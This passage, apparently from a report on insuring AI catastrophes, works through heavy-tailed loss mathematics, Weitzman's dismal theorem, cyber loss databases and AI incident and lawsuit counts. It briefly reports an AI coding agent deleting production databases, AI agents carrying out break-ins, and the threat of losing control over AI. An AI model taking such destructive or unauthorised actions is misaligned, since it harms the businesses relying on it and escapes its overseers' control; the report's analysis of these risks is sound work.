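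Actuaries call this average the limited expected value. Bodoff (2013), in *An Actuarial Model of Excess of Policy Limits Losses*, gives the standard formula, which counts losses below the limit in full and each larger loss as equal to the limit. The same figure comes from adding up the chance that the payment exceeds each amount between zero and the limit, L. For a Pareto loss that chance is 1 up to m, and (m/x)^α from there to L. The expected payment per loss is therefore

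E[min(X, L)] = m + ∫ₘᴸ (m/x)^α dx = m[(L/m)^(1 − α) − α]/(1 − α)

or m[1 + ln(L/m)] if α is exactly 1. With an m of $1 million, the results are:

| Policy limit | α = 0.8 | α = 1 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $3.9 million | $3.3 million | $2.8 million |
| $1 billion | $15.9 million | $7.9 million | $4.7 million |
| $1 trillion | $75.2 million | $14.8 million | $5.7 million |
| None | Infinite | Infinite | $6.0 million |

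These are costs per event, so if an event has a 1 percent annual chance, the pure premium is a hundredth of the figure shown.

The expected cost of a policy with a limit stays finite and changes smoothly as α crosses 1. At a $10 million limit, an insurer that assumed an α of 1.2 when the true value was 0.8 would underestimate its expected cost by 27 percent, which a cautious loading might cover. At a $1 billion limit, the true expected cost would be more than three times its estimate. The error is much larger for a reinsurer or government that covers only the largest losses. If it paid the part of each loss between $1 billion and $1 trillion, its expected cost per event would be $59 million at an α of 0.8 and $0.9 million at 1.2.

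The formula depends on the ratio of the limit to the smallest loss. Suppose a policy covers only catastrophes of $100 million or more, up to a limit of $1 billion. The expected payment per event is $392 million at an α of 0.8 and $285 million at 1.2. For such a policy, an insurer should worry less about α than about how often a catastrophe will happen.

The exponent α also affects how much capital the insurer needs. Suppose an insurer covers one loss a year, with a minimum loss m of $1 million and a limit of $1 billion, and must survive all but the worst year in 200. It needs about $752 million to pay claims if α is 0.8 and $83 million if α is 1.2. If capital beyond expected claims costs 10 percent a year, the price before other expenses is roughly $90 million when α is 0.8 and $12.5 million when α is 1.2.

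A limit makes pooling useful again, since a capped loss has a finite variance. With a tail exponent α of 0.8 and a limit of $1 billion, an insurer would need to pool about 2,500 independent losses to reduce the standard deviation of total claims to a tenth of their expected value. With a limit of $1 trillion, it would need more than 460,000. *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling* (Nguyen, Wirjanto and Yang, 2025) studies pools that cover only a capped part of each member's loss, as the Caribbean's catastrophe insurance pool does. Its model allows any positive tail exponent, including those that give an infinite mean. Members can reduce their risk by joining, unless the deductible is so high that they still bear the severe loss they joined to avoid.

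### Estimating the exponent

The Hill estimator, the common method of estimating α, uses only the largest losses in a record. An analyst divides each of the k largest losses by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and takes the reciprocal of the average. Chen and Wang suggest using roughly the top 1 to 5 percent of losses. The standard error is about α/√k, so an estimate of 1 based on 25 large losses has a 95 percent interval of about 0.6 to 1.4. To narrow the interval to 0.8 to 1.2, an insurer would need about 100 large losses, and so a record of 2,000 to 10,000 losses. Even then, the estimate may change with the choice of k and can be misleading if successive losses are related.

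Chen and Wang list published estimates of the tail exponent below 1 for several kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear accidents and cyber losses. An insurer of AI catastrophes has no comparable record and would have to use an exponent estimated for another risk. Insurers can withdraw from a market without believing that the mean is infinite. Milliman recounts that after the 1994 Northridge earthquake, insurers decided they had underestimated how heavy the tail of California's earthquake losses was. By January 1995, companies with 93 percent of the state's homeowners market had restricted or stopped sales.

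### When limits do not remove the problem

Powers (2010), in *Infinite-mean losses*, argued that policy limits cannot prevent infinite means. This is wrong for a single capped payment, whose mean cannot exceed the cap, but it can be true of an insurer's total payments if the limit applies to each claim separately and the number of claims has an infinite mean.

Powers and Xu give an example of such a claim count, for medical expenses at companies of very different sizes. The chance of at least k claims is 1/(k + 1), which means a 1 percent chance of 99 or more and a 0.1 percent chance of 999 or more. Even if the insurer pays at most $100,000 per claim, its expected total payout is infinite if a fixed fraction of claims reach that limit. Dai and colleagues think heavy-tailed claim counts are quite common, because customers differ so much in how often they claim. Liability claims against an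 AI developer could follow a similar pattern if one faulty model could harm anywhere from a few people to many millions.

An insurer can prevent this by limiting the total it will pay under each policy in a year. The model cyber wording that Gen Re describes similarly caps all loss from a single widespread event, regardless of the number of claims. Powers's conclusion therefore applies to policies that limit each claim but not the total, or to an insurer that does not limit how many policies it sells.

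An insurer may also have to pay more than the policy limit for legal reasons. Bodoff studies these excess losses, which can arise, for example, when a court finds that the insurer unreasonably refused to settle a claim within the limit. For a frontier developer's policy, the excess could be many times the limit. An insurer that relied on the limit to make its expected cost finite would need to know how often courts set limits aside.

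### Why finite wealth helps so little

No financial loss has an infinite mean, because the world's wealth is finite, and an insurer could use that wealth as a policy limit. Suppose the maximum is $500 trillion. With an m of $1 million and an α of 0.8, the mean loss is then about $271 million instead of infinite. But almost three-quarters of that figure comes from the part of losses above $1 trillion, and only one event in 63,000 is that large. After 1,000 events, an insurer's average loss would typically be around $30 million, about a ninth of the true mean. On average, only one event in about 9 million would reach the maximum.

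Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models on similar grounds. These models often fit the data better than the alternatives, and imposing a bound can give misleading results. Whether or not a distant maximum exists, the average loss in a record of realistic length behaves as though the mean were infinite. An insurer with $10 billion of capital fails once its losses exceed that amount, long before they reach the world's total wealth, so it needs a limit related to its own capital.

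## Weitzman's dismal theorem and undefined expected damages

A policy limit keeps an insurer's expected payment finite even when the average loss is infinite. The best-known infinite result in the economics of catastrophe, the dismal theorem, concerns how much people would pay for protection, not the average loss. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman presented it in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Under the theorem's assumptions, the amount people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption has no finite bound. If an insurer's costs were unbounded in the same way, no premium would be high enough to cover them.

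### Deriving the theorem

Let present consumption be 1 and future consumption be C, where consumption is everything people have to live on after subtracting the damage from any catastrophe. Weitzman measures growth by the logarithm Y = ln C. Y is 0 if consumption stays the same, about −0.7 if it halves, and about −4.6 if it falls to 1 percent of today's level.

He assumes that people's wellbeing, or utility, is

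U(C) = C^(1 − η)/(1 − η)

where η measures aversion to risk. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because people react in the same way to a given percentage loss whether they are rich or poor. The value of a little extra consumption is the slope of this curve, C^(−η). If η is 2, a common estimate, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people left with 1 percent.

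In units of present consumption, one guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore worth

M = βC^(−η) = βe^(−ηY)

where β is at most 1 and allows for people's preference for having things sooner. Nobody knows Y in advance, so the price people would pay is the average of M over all possible futures, written E[M].

Suppose first that Y follows a normal distribution with mean μ and a known standard deviation s. A standard formula then gives

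E[M] = β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

which is finite. With β at 1, μ at 0 and η at 2, this is e^(2s²). If s is 0.5, so that an outcome one standard deviation below the mean cuts consumption by about 40 percent, the price is 1.65 units.

The difficulty arises when people do not know s and have to estimate it from past observations. In *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, Weitzman (2007) assumes that people start with a belief about s proportional to 1/s, a standard choice that favours no particular scale, and update it with n observations. The chance that the true s exceeds some large value then falls roughly as s^(−n). With ten observations, doubling s divides this chance by about 1,000. But doubling s also raises the price, e^(2s²), to its fourth power, so the price goes from 7.4 units when s is 1 to about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 80 trillion when s is 4. Because the price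 grows faster than the chance falls, the average price over all possible values of s is infinite.

The same result follows from the distribution of Y itself. Averaging the normal curves over every possible s gives a Student-t distribution,

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n + 1)/2)

where v is the average squared deviation in the sample. In the middle it looks almost the same as a normal curve. Far from the middle, the normal curve falls as e^(−y²/2s²), but the Student-t falls only as a power, |y|^(−(n + 1)). To find E[M], one multiplies f(y) by βe^(−ηy) and adds up over all y. As y becomes very negative, the exponential grows faster than the power shrinks, and the sum has no limit. This happens for any finite number of observations and any η above zero.

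The theorem does not require shocks to be normally distributed. Weitzman's 2009 version allows almost any distribution of shocks, including one with a definite worst case for each value of s, and a starting belief about s proportional to s^(−k) for any k. The distribution of Y then has a power-law tail of order n + k (*Quantitative Methods in Finance*, 2026). The crucial assumption is that the starting belief falls no faster than some power of s as s grows. If it falls faster, E[M] is finite, but its size depends on that belief.

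### The floor under consumption

To get a finite number, Weitzman sets a floor, D, which represents starvation. People whose consumption drops below D die, and he sets the utility of death at zero. He then ties D to the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of dying. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death places a value of $10 million on a statistical life. Let λ be this value as a multiple of present consumption. In the model, λ equals the utility of being alive at present consumption divided by the value of an extra unit there, which gives

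D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η − 1))

or simply 1/(1 + λ) when η is 2. Weitzman puts λ at about 100 for an individual, so D is about 1 percent of present consumption. He thinks the figure for a whole civilization is presumably much higher. At a λ of 1,000, D is 0.1 percent. The formal theorem says that E[M] grows without limit as λ does, because the floor then approaches zero.

How quickly it grows depends on how much people know. The table continues the example above, with an estimated s of 0.5, and treats consumption below the floor as equal to the floor.

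| Floor, as a share of present consumption | λ | Price if s is known | Price after 10 observations | Price after 4 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 120 |
| 0.01% | About 10,000 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3,300 |
| 0.0001% | About 1 million | 1.6 | 75 | 6 million |

The choice of floor determines the answer when there are four observations, but with ten it hardly matters unless the floor is extremely low. Weitzman accepts that conventional analysis works when n + k is large relative to λ. He argues that for a few threats n + k is small, and that nobody knows λ even roughly.

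### In what sense this is a price of insurance

E[M] is the price of a unit of consumption that arrives in every future, so it is more like the price of a safe bond than of a fire policy. Weitzman treats it as catastrophe insurance because nearly all of the unit's value can come from the few futures in which people have almost nothing. E[M] is also the price of only the first small unit, and the total people would pay cannot exceed what they have. In Weitzman's example, there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With an η of 2 and a λ of 1,000, people would pay 83 percent of their consumption to avoid it. By the same calculation, they would pay 33 percent if λ were 100 and 98 percent if it were 10,000.

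These prices are what buyers would be willing to pay, not what it would cost a seller to provide the protection. A homeowner may value fire cover at far more than the $200 a year it costs in claims, but the insurer still starts from the $200 when setting the premium. Weitzman also uses "insurance" against climate change to refer mostly to measures that make the worst outcomes less likely, such as cutting emissions, rather than to insurance policies.

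### Does the result need more than a fat tail?

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, argues that a fat tail alone cannot produce the infinity. The value of an extra unit of consumption must also rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and rise faster than the probability of such low consumption falls. He illustrates this with a simpler model in which the chance that consumption falls below a small level c is proportional to c^a. E[M] is then finite as long as η is less than a.

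To estimate a, Nordhaus examined falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15 percent, he estimated it at 4.2. He concluded that, even with an exponent of 3, an infinite result would require risk aversion of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But 4 is the threshold at which expected utility becomes infinite, while the price of a guaranteed unit becomes infinite at 3. (His formula uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one lower than the tail exponent he estimated.) For the very largest falls, his estimates drop to about 2.3, with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.8. At 2.3, an η of 2 is just low enough to keep the price finite.

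Weitzman's model also has a much heavier tail than Nordhaus's, because its power law applies to ln C rather than C. In the ten-observation example, consumption below 0.01 percent of today's level is about 700 times less likely than consumption below 1 percent, compared with 100 million times less likely in Nordhaus's model with an exponent of 4. National output records cannot show which model is more accurate for a global catastrophe, since no country in the sample experienced one.

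Nordhaus's second objection is to the utility function. Suppose an asteroid might destroy everything and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. The function implies that society should pay no matter how small the probability, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and Weitzman does not think one should. He uses his floor to rule it out. The remaining dispute is over how much the answer depends on where the floor is.

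### Bounded utility and thin tails

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, put an upper limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption. In *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, Conte and Kelly (2021) report that he then found cases in which people would pay more to reduce a thin-tailed risk than a fat-tailed one. Suppose an extra unit is never worth more than 25 times its current value, the value it has when consumption has fallen by 80 percent and η is 2. A thin-tailed risk with a 10 percent chance of exactly that loss adds 2.5 to the price of a guaranteed unit. A fat-tailed risk with a 2 percent chance of that loss or worse adds only 0.5, however bad the worst outcomes are. With a limit on the value of an extra unit, the probability of serious losses can matter more than the shape of the far tail.

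Pindyck also doubted that the tail is known to be fat, and Conte and Kelly agree that the evidence has not settled whether climate losses have a fat or thin tail. Even the theoretical case for a fat tail depends on the choice of prior, or starting belief. Antony Millner pointed out in 2013 that a common alternative, the maximum entropy prior, leads to a thin tail, so the infinity does not arise.

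A limit on utility or damage still needs a value, and the studies that Conte and Kelly survey differ on how much the choice matters. Newbold and Daigneault found that people would pay 10 percent of consumption a year to eliminate warming if consumption could not fall below 0.5 percent of its current level, and 99 percent if the floor were one ten-millionth of that level. Costello and colleagues instead capped the temperature rise, and their answer stayed between 3 and 5 percent of consumption when they moved the cap from 20°C to 50°C. The cap mattered little because they had assumed that very high temperatures do fairly mild damage, with 11°C of warming reducing output by only 20 percent.

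### Is the infinite price a trivial case?

McKitrick, in *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, argues that the infinity comes from an approximation. He reads ln C as an approximation of the percentage change in consumption, accurate only for changes of up to about 15 percent, and replaces it with the exact change, C − 1. He then assumes that every outcome between a worst case and a 50 percent gain is equally likely. With an η of 2 and a discount rate of 2.3 percent over 200 years, the price of insurance is 0.9 percent of current consumption if the worst case is a 25 percent loss, and 13.3 percent if it is a 95 percent loss. The price is infinite only if the worst case is a total loss. McKitrick considers this trivial, because an insurance market could not exist in such a world.

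The charge that Weitzman relies on an approximation is mistaken, because he defines Y as ln C, so C equals e^Y exactly, however large the change. McKitrick gets finite prices because he chose a distribution whose worst case is less than a total loss. His formula is also very sensitive to that worst case. Moving it from a 95 percent to a 99 percent loss raises the price from 13 to 67 percent of current consumption, and at a 99.9 percent loss the price is 667 percent.

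His point about transferring wealth is stronger. If people can set aside something that is certain to reach the future, nobody in the future will be left with nothing. With an η of 2, setting aside 1 percent of present consumption means that a further unit can never be worth more than 10,000 times its present value. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange made a similar argument in 2009, as did Larry Karp, who showed that a society with such a safe store would never transfer more than half of its consumption. So even if the first small amount of protection has an infinite price, the total worth transferring need not be infinite or even very large. Millner replied that the savings themselves might not survive the catastrophe. If they are likely enough to fail in the worst futures, the dismal result can hold again.

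### Weitzman's restatement

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) answered his critics by relying less on the theorem. He called infinity a "side show" and wrote that anyone can remove it by limiting utility or cutting off the distribution, but that the answer then depends on details nobody can check.

Weitzman's clearest example uses the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fitted a normal curve and a Pareto curve to the same two judgements, a 50 percent chance of more than 3°C and a 15 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. But the chance of more than 10°C is 1.4 percent on the Pareto curve and 7 in 10 million on the normal curve, a 20,000-fold difference.

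Weitzman also conceded part of Nordhaus's point, that a fat tail for temperature has little effect unless very high temperatures are ruinous. In a leading economic model they are not, since 10°C of warming reduces output by 19 percent. Two centuries of growth at 2 percent would then make the world 44 times as rich instead of 55 times. Weitzman found this implausible but admitted that he had no objective way to measure the true damage.

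Weitzman roughly estimated what people would pay to avoid such warming. A statistical life in the United States is worth about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. Each person would therefore pay about ten years' income to avoid a 1 in 20 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. He called the figure "extraordinarily nonrobust" and offered it to show how hard it is to put an upper bound on the value of protection.

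This version of the argument is more modest and easier to defend. Cost-benefit analysis remains usable, but its result may depend more on the analyst's assumptions about the tail than on any evidence. Anyone estimating the total social cost of an AI catastrophe has the same problem, though it is much smaller for an insurer with a policy limit.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Weitzman's theorem shows that the value of protection is unbounded, but not that the expected loss in money is infinite or that nobody knows the probability. People in his model cannot lose more than everything they have, so their loss from today's level never exceeds one unit. They also have probabilities, since they hold a complete distribution for Y and act on it. Weitzman even suggests that the theorem makes a separate theory of ambiguity aversion unnecessary in such cases, because ordinary expected utility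 already makes people strongly averse to an unknown spread.

Suppose an insurer offers a frontier developer liability cover with a $1 billion limit and estimates a 1 percent chance of a claim each year. The limit caps the expected annual payment at $10 million, even if the developer's possible losses have an infinite mean.

If protection has unbounded value, buyers will pay more, which makes the policy easier to sell. But the insurer's costs can rise too, because its investors are also consumers. In Weitzman's model, they value money more when everyone is poor, so they would want extra compensation for having to pay claims then. The fair premium is the expected payment multiplied by C^(−η), where C is the share of consumption left after the event and η is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A $50 billion catastrophe is less than a tenth of 1 percent of annual world output, so the adjustment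 would be negligible. For a policy with a $1 billion limit and an expected payment of $10 million, a catastrophe that halved world consumption would raise the premium to $40 million if η is 2. If the catastrophe cut consumption by 90 percent, the premium would equal the $1 billion limit, and the policy would be pointless. The insurer would probably also have failed in a catastrophe that large.

An unknown probability is a more serious obstacle to setting a premium. Suppose experts can say only that the annual chance of a $1 billion claim is between 0.1 and 5 percent. The expected payment is then between $1 million and $50 million. An insurer that considered the two extremes equally likely would start from $25.5 million. If it charged $50 million to be safe, a developer who believed the 0.1 percent figure would be paying fifty times its expected claims. An insurer that sold several such policies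 might also be wrong about all of them in the same direction. If the experts could not agree on any range, the insurer would know only that the premium need not exceed the $1 billion payout. The premium is always finite, but it may be little more than a guess, and experiments could test how underwriters respond to that uncertainty.

The distinction also matters for proposals to extend cover beyond what one insurer can offer. Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. These investors can lose only what they put in, so the calculation for a capped policy also applies to them. Trout and colleagues also suggest a residual liability scheme, in which the rest of the AI industry would pay what a bankrupt developer could not. An infinite mean loss would be a problem for the companies in this scheme unless the law capped their contributions.

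### Applying the theorem to AI

Few writers on AI have used the theorem. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in his 2009 list of threats whose worst case might be comparable to that of climate change, and said that each might deserve its own analysis. Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" in a similar list, but neither of them took the idea further.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set out AI scenarios that range from human extinction to unprecedented economic growth, and describe their probabilities as highly uncertain. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk is justified in most of the scenarios it considers, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight. This result concerns society's spending on prevention, not insurance premiums. *When Does Regulation by Insurance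 Work?* (2025) calls literally existential risks "obviously (commercially) uninsurable", and its author has proposed elsewhere that government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums based on risk.

The theorem applies to AI only if the scale of possible harm is uncertain and has no reliable upper limit. Weitzman used this standard to compare other threats with climate change. He thought asteroids less worrying because past collisions show how rare large ones are, and genetically modified crops less worrying because countless mutations in nature have not produced a plant that overruns the rest. Advanced AI has no comparable record and no accepted theory that limits the damage, so by his standard it looks more like climate change. However, Weitzman was writing in 2009, and he said his ranking of the other threats below climate change might be little more than "raw intuition".

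The catastrophe would also have to threaten most of what people have. Weitzman excluded risks that affect only a small part of society's wealth, which rules out a faulty update to a foundation model and most AI-enabled cyberattacks, even those costing tens of billions of dollars. The theorem is relevant mainly to a loss of control over AI or an AI-enabled pandemic, and only if the value of extra consumption keeps rising as people approach destitution.

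Finally, the protection would have to work in the worst outcomes. Insurance is unlikely to, because after such a collapse there might be no solvent insurer to pay the claim and little to buy with the money. Safety research and other precautions have to succeed before the event, so their value does not depend on an insurer surviving it.

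## Loss records from cyber events and AI incidents

When a new risk has no claims history, insurers usually use the history of the most similar risk that has one. For AI, that is cyber risk, for which researchers have more than twenty years of recorded losses from hacking, data leaks and system failures. There are also records of AI incidents, but they consist mostly of news reports and lawsuits rather than costs.

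### What cyber losses look like

Eling, Ibragimov and Ning compared three databases in *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (2023). The largest, from the data company Advisen, has about 111,000 incidents but a known financial loss for only 5,789. SAS OpRisk lists operational losses of every kind above $100,000, and a text search found 2,123 cyber events in it. The third, kept by the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, has 6,733 data breaches and gives the number of records exposed instead of the cost.

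Most cyber losses are small. In Advisen's data, half of the malicious incidents with a known cost came to less than $150,000, and three-quarters to less than $1.1 million. A few enormous losses raised the mean to $17.8 million. The cheaper three-quarters of incidents can account for at most 5 percent of the total cost, so an insurer that had seen only ordinary claims would know very little about its average claim.

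How little depends on the tail exponent, α, since the average of past claims never settles if α is 1 or below.

### Hill's estimator at work

A small invented record shows how the Hill estimator can mislead. Suppose an analyst sets a threshold of $10 million and finds four larger losses, of $15, $20, $30 and $40 million. The natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold are 0.41, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39. These average 0.90, and the reciprocal gives an α of 1.12, which implies a finite mean. Adding one loss of $500 million, whose log ratio is 3.91, raises the average to 1.50 and lowers α to 0.67, which implies an infinite mean.

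The estimate also depends on the threshold. If the analyst lowers it to $1 million, which adds losses of $2, $3, $5 and $10 million, α falls again, to 0.36. The formula assumes that all losses above the threshold follow a power law, but smaller losses often don't.

Real data behave similarly. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) uses 3,792 losses from Advisen's record for 2008 to 2020 and gives summary figures for each industry. The last two columns below are rough calculations from those figures. Each comes from fitting a power law through only two points. The first column uses the median and the 75th percentile, and the second uses the 75th percentile and the largest loss.

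| Industry | Losses | Median | Top quarter starts at | Largest | α, median to top quarter | α, top quarter to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 668 | $38,000 | $1.0 million | $5.0 billion | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Professional services | 442 | $50,000 | $0.8 million | $4.0 billion | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Finance and insurance | 1,027 | $98,000 | $1.4 million | $460 million | 0.26 | 0.96 |
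| Health care | 289 | $200,000 | $0.9 million | $190 million | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Education | 146 | $135,000 | $0.7 million | $26 million | 0.41 | 1.01 |

In every industry the exponent is lower for mid-sized losses than for the largest ones, so a threshold set too low makes the tail look heavier than it is. The figures in the last column are mostly below 1, but each depends heavily on one loss. The largest loss in the information industry makes up about 62 percent of the industry's recorded total. If that loss had been $500 million, the industry's figure would be 0.82 instead of 0.60.

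Eling and colleagues were much more careful. They used both Hill's estimator and a regression that measures how quickly a loss's rank falls as its size grows. They also used simulated data to test twelve automatic ways of choosing the threshold. Even the two best gave exponents that were too low, though the regression reduced this error considerably. They concluded that cyber losses have an infinite mean in most cases. They also found that the exponent had fallen over time for malicious events but was unchanged or rising for negligence.

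These results agree with the exponents below 1 that Chen and Wang collected. The tail seems very heavy, but a few hundred losses are too few to determine whether α is 0.7 or 1.1 for a given industry.

### Late, missing and doubtful losses

Databases also record cyber events late. In Advisen's data, the first notice came on average 182 days after the event, and the database entry another 836 days after that. The second delay is long partly because Advisen entered many old events between 2016 and 2018. These delays always make the most recent years appear to have fewer events than they did. Eling and colleagues reconstructed the database as it stood in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021, and each time malicious events appeared to be declining just before the cut-off. After correcting for the delay, they found that malicious events had grown exponentially over two decades.

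Reporting delays may be getting longer. According to UNSW Business School's *Data breach reporting crisis*, it took two quarters for California regulators to hear of 65 percent of the larger breaches from early 2012, and three quarters to hear of the same share from late 2021.

The evidence on severity is much less stable. In a draft of the same paper, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2022) found that losses were getting smaller. By June 2023 they found no significant change, and they later reported that losses from malicious events had been growing since 2018. An insurer could reasonably build rising frequency into its prices on this evidence, but I would be wary of a severity trend that changes between versions of the paper.

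Unreported losses can also distort the exponent α. If each tenfold increase in the size of a loss doubles the chance that it becomes public, the measured exponent is lower than the true one by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. A true α of 1.2, with a finite mean, would then appear as 0.9. If companies hide the same share of losses at every size, α does not change. Eling and colleagues used the introduction of US breach notification laws to test for selective reporting and found no strong evidence of a serious problem. However, these laws require a company to disclose a breach, but not necessarily what it cost.

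The largest recorded losses may also be wrong. Peters and colleagues list several possible sources of error, including rounding, partial settlements and huge reported totals that may never have become real costs. They therefore tried trimmed versions of Hill's estimator, which leave out some of the largest losses. Trimming is defensible if a figure comes from an early press report of a loss that nobody ever paid, but if the loss was real, trimming removes the kind of event that ruins insurers.

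### From exponent to premium

Peters and colleagues then calculated what an insurer would charge in each industry under different estimates of the exponent. They used the zero utility principle, which sets the premium so that a risk-averse insurer is equally well off with or without the policy. Depending on the method, the same loss data produced premiums ranging from affordable to so high that the risk was uninsurable.

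Policy limits reduce this problem because the exponent has little effect on the expected cost of a policy with a low limit. Disagreement over the exponent is therefore tolerable for ordinary cyber policies but very expensive for cover with limits of $1 billion or more.

### AI's incidents and lawsuits

The most useful count of AI incidents and lawsuits is in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026), by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND. Hinton (2026) gives their main figures in *RAND Read The Filings*. Romanosky and Robinson examined 713 generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public archive based largely on press reports, and found that 599 (84 percent) involved misinformation or deepfakes. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits they examined, 150 (60 percent) concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained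 their models.

The harms reported in the press are mostly different from those that reach the courts. *Visible to the Court* (2026) found a similar gap for AI in general. Intellectual property accounted for 29 percent of US federal court opinions on AI, but the closest category made up only 0.2 percent of recorded incidents. Failures of AI systems themselves, which are what most insurance buyers worry about, made up 26 percent of incidents and had no clear counterpart among the opinions. Companies that only use AI rarely appear in the RAND data, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*.

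Recorded AI incidents are rising quickly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which counted 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and argues that these counts are far too low because companies have commercial reasons not to report incidents. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 entries between May and July 2026.

Incident totals depend heavily on who compiles them. The OECD's monitor, which draws on news coverage and includes hazards as well as actual harm, listed about 19,000 items in November 2026. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. Many entries do not resemble insurance claims. One recent OECD item concerns faulty bots that posted identical comments under Italian politicians' posts. A simple count would give it the same weight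 as the break-ins by AI agents that Ortutay (2026) lists in *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*.

An insurer also needs to know how much AI is used, just as a motor insurer needs to know the miles driven. Trout and colleagues built rough indices of incidents and AI usage for 2023 to 2025. Incidents grew nearly fourfold and usage about nineteenfold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by 80 percent. The result held in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the data sources. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on only three annual data points and that the incident index mixes press reports with lawsuits, banned accounts and content moderation. Even if the result is right, a customer whose use of AI grew as fast as the usage index would have had nearly four times as many incidents in 2025 as in 2023, and a flat premium per customer would have fallen well behind the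 growth in incidents.

### Known losses and who would have paid

The known losses from AI incidents differ by a factor of more than a million, from the CAD 812 a tribunal awarded a passenger in the Air Canada chatbot case to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over its use of pirated books in training. Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) gives a median of $4 million for settled AI lawsuits, a figure from the insurance start-up Testudo, and mentions a deepfake scam that tricked an executive into transferring millions. Most disputes never reach a published settlement, so that median is probably a poor guide to the typical AI loss.

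Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, citing the progression from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. This is plausible, but a handful of prominent cases cannot establish a trend.

Insurers would have paid for few of these losses. The Air Canada award is smaller than almost any commercial deductible. Liability policies often exclude deliberate acts and many intellectual property claims, so a developer could not count on one to pay a settlement like Anthropic's. Crime or cyber insurance may cover a company's losses from a deepfake. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes how an AI coding agent deleted production databases at PocketOS Software in April 2026. A claim for that loss might have depended on whether the policy required an outside attacker.

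Many victims of AI incidents have no contract with anyone involved. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, and that malicious use was a common cause. Someone whose face appears in a deepfake usually has no insurance that covers the harm. They could sue, but the deepfake's creator may be impossible to find, and the AI developer may not be liable.

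Insurers are paying some AI claims without labelling them as such. Underwriters of lawyers' professional liability cover report rising losses as firms adopt AI, according to *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market* (Snape, 2026). *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from Allianz Commercial that confirmed AI claims understate the real exposure because other losses sit inside cyber, directors' and liability policies. Insurers may therefore have better data than the public, but they would have to review old claims to find it.

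### A record without a catastrophe

None of the recorded losses is a catastrophe that an AI system caused or enabled. Anthropic's settlement is large enough to count as one, but it arose from how the company obtained books, not from anything an AI system did.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which is 5 percent when rn is about 3. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT, so even at a rate of 0.75 a year, there would have been a 5 percent chance of seeing no catastrophe. If developers are counted separately, five developers over four years make 20 developer-years, which is compatible at the same threshold with a rate of up to 15 percent a year for each developer. To rule out a rate of 1 percent, an insurer would need about 300 developer-years without a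 catastrophe, or 60 years with five developers.

That calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, but Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. Loss data that arrive a year late therefore come from agents that could complete tasks only about an eighth as long as current agents can. If only the past year's models are similar enough to next year's to predict their risk, five developers provide only five relevant developer-years of data, and an annual rate of 60 percent per developer would still be compatible with the record.

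Cyber data can fill part of the gap. AI-enabled hacking is a cyber risk, and its results already appear in the cyber record. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites a one-year rise of 89 percent in attacks by adversaries using AI. A cyber exponent is a sensible starting point for this kind of loss. It is much harder to justify for a pandemic or a loss of control, which have different causes and would injure people as well as businesses. Even for software failures, the cyber databases mostly describe losses at individual organisations. A faulty model update that cost 4,000 companies $1 million each could appear as 4,000 modest losses, but an insurer would face a single $4 billion event. This is partly why insurers use modelled cyber catastrophes.

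To set a price, an insurer also needs to know how often events above $500 million happen, which the exponent doesn't measure. The exponent only gives the share of those events that will exceed a larger amount, such as $50 billion. That share is about 6 percent if α is 0.6 and about 1 percent if α is 1.

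## Tests and incidents: do AI failures strike many firms together?

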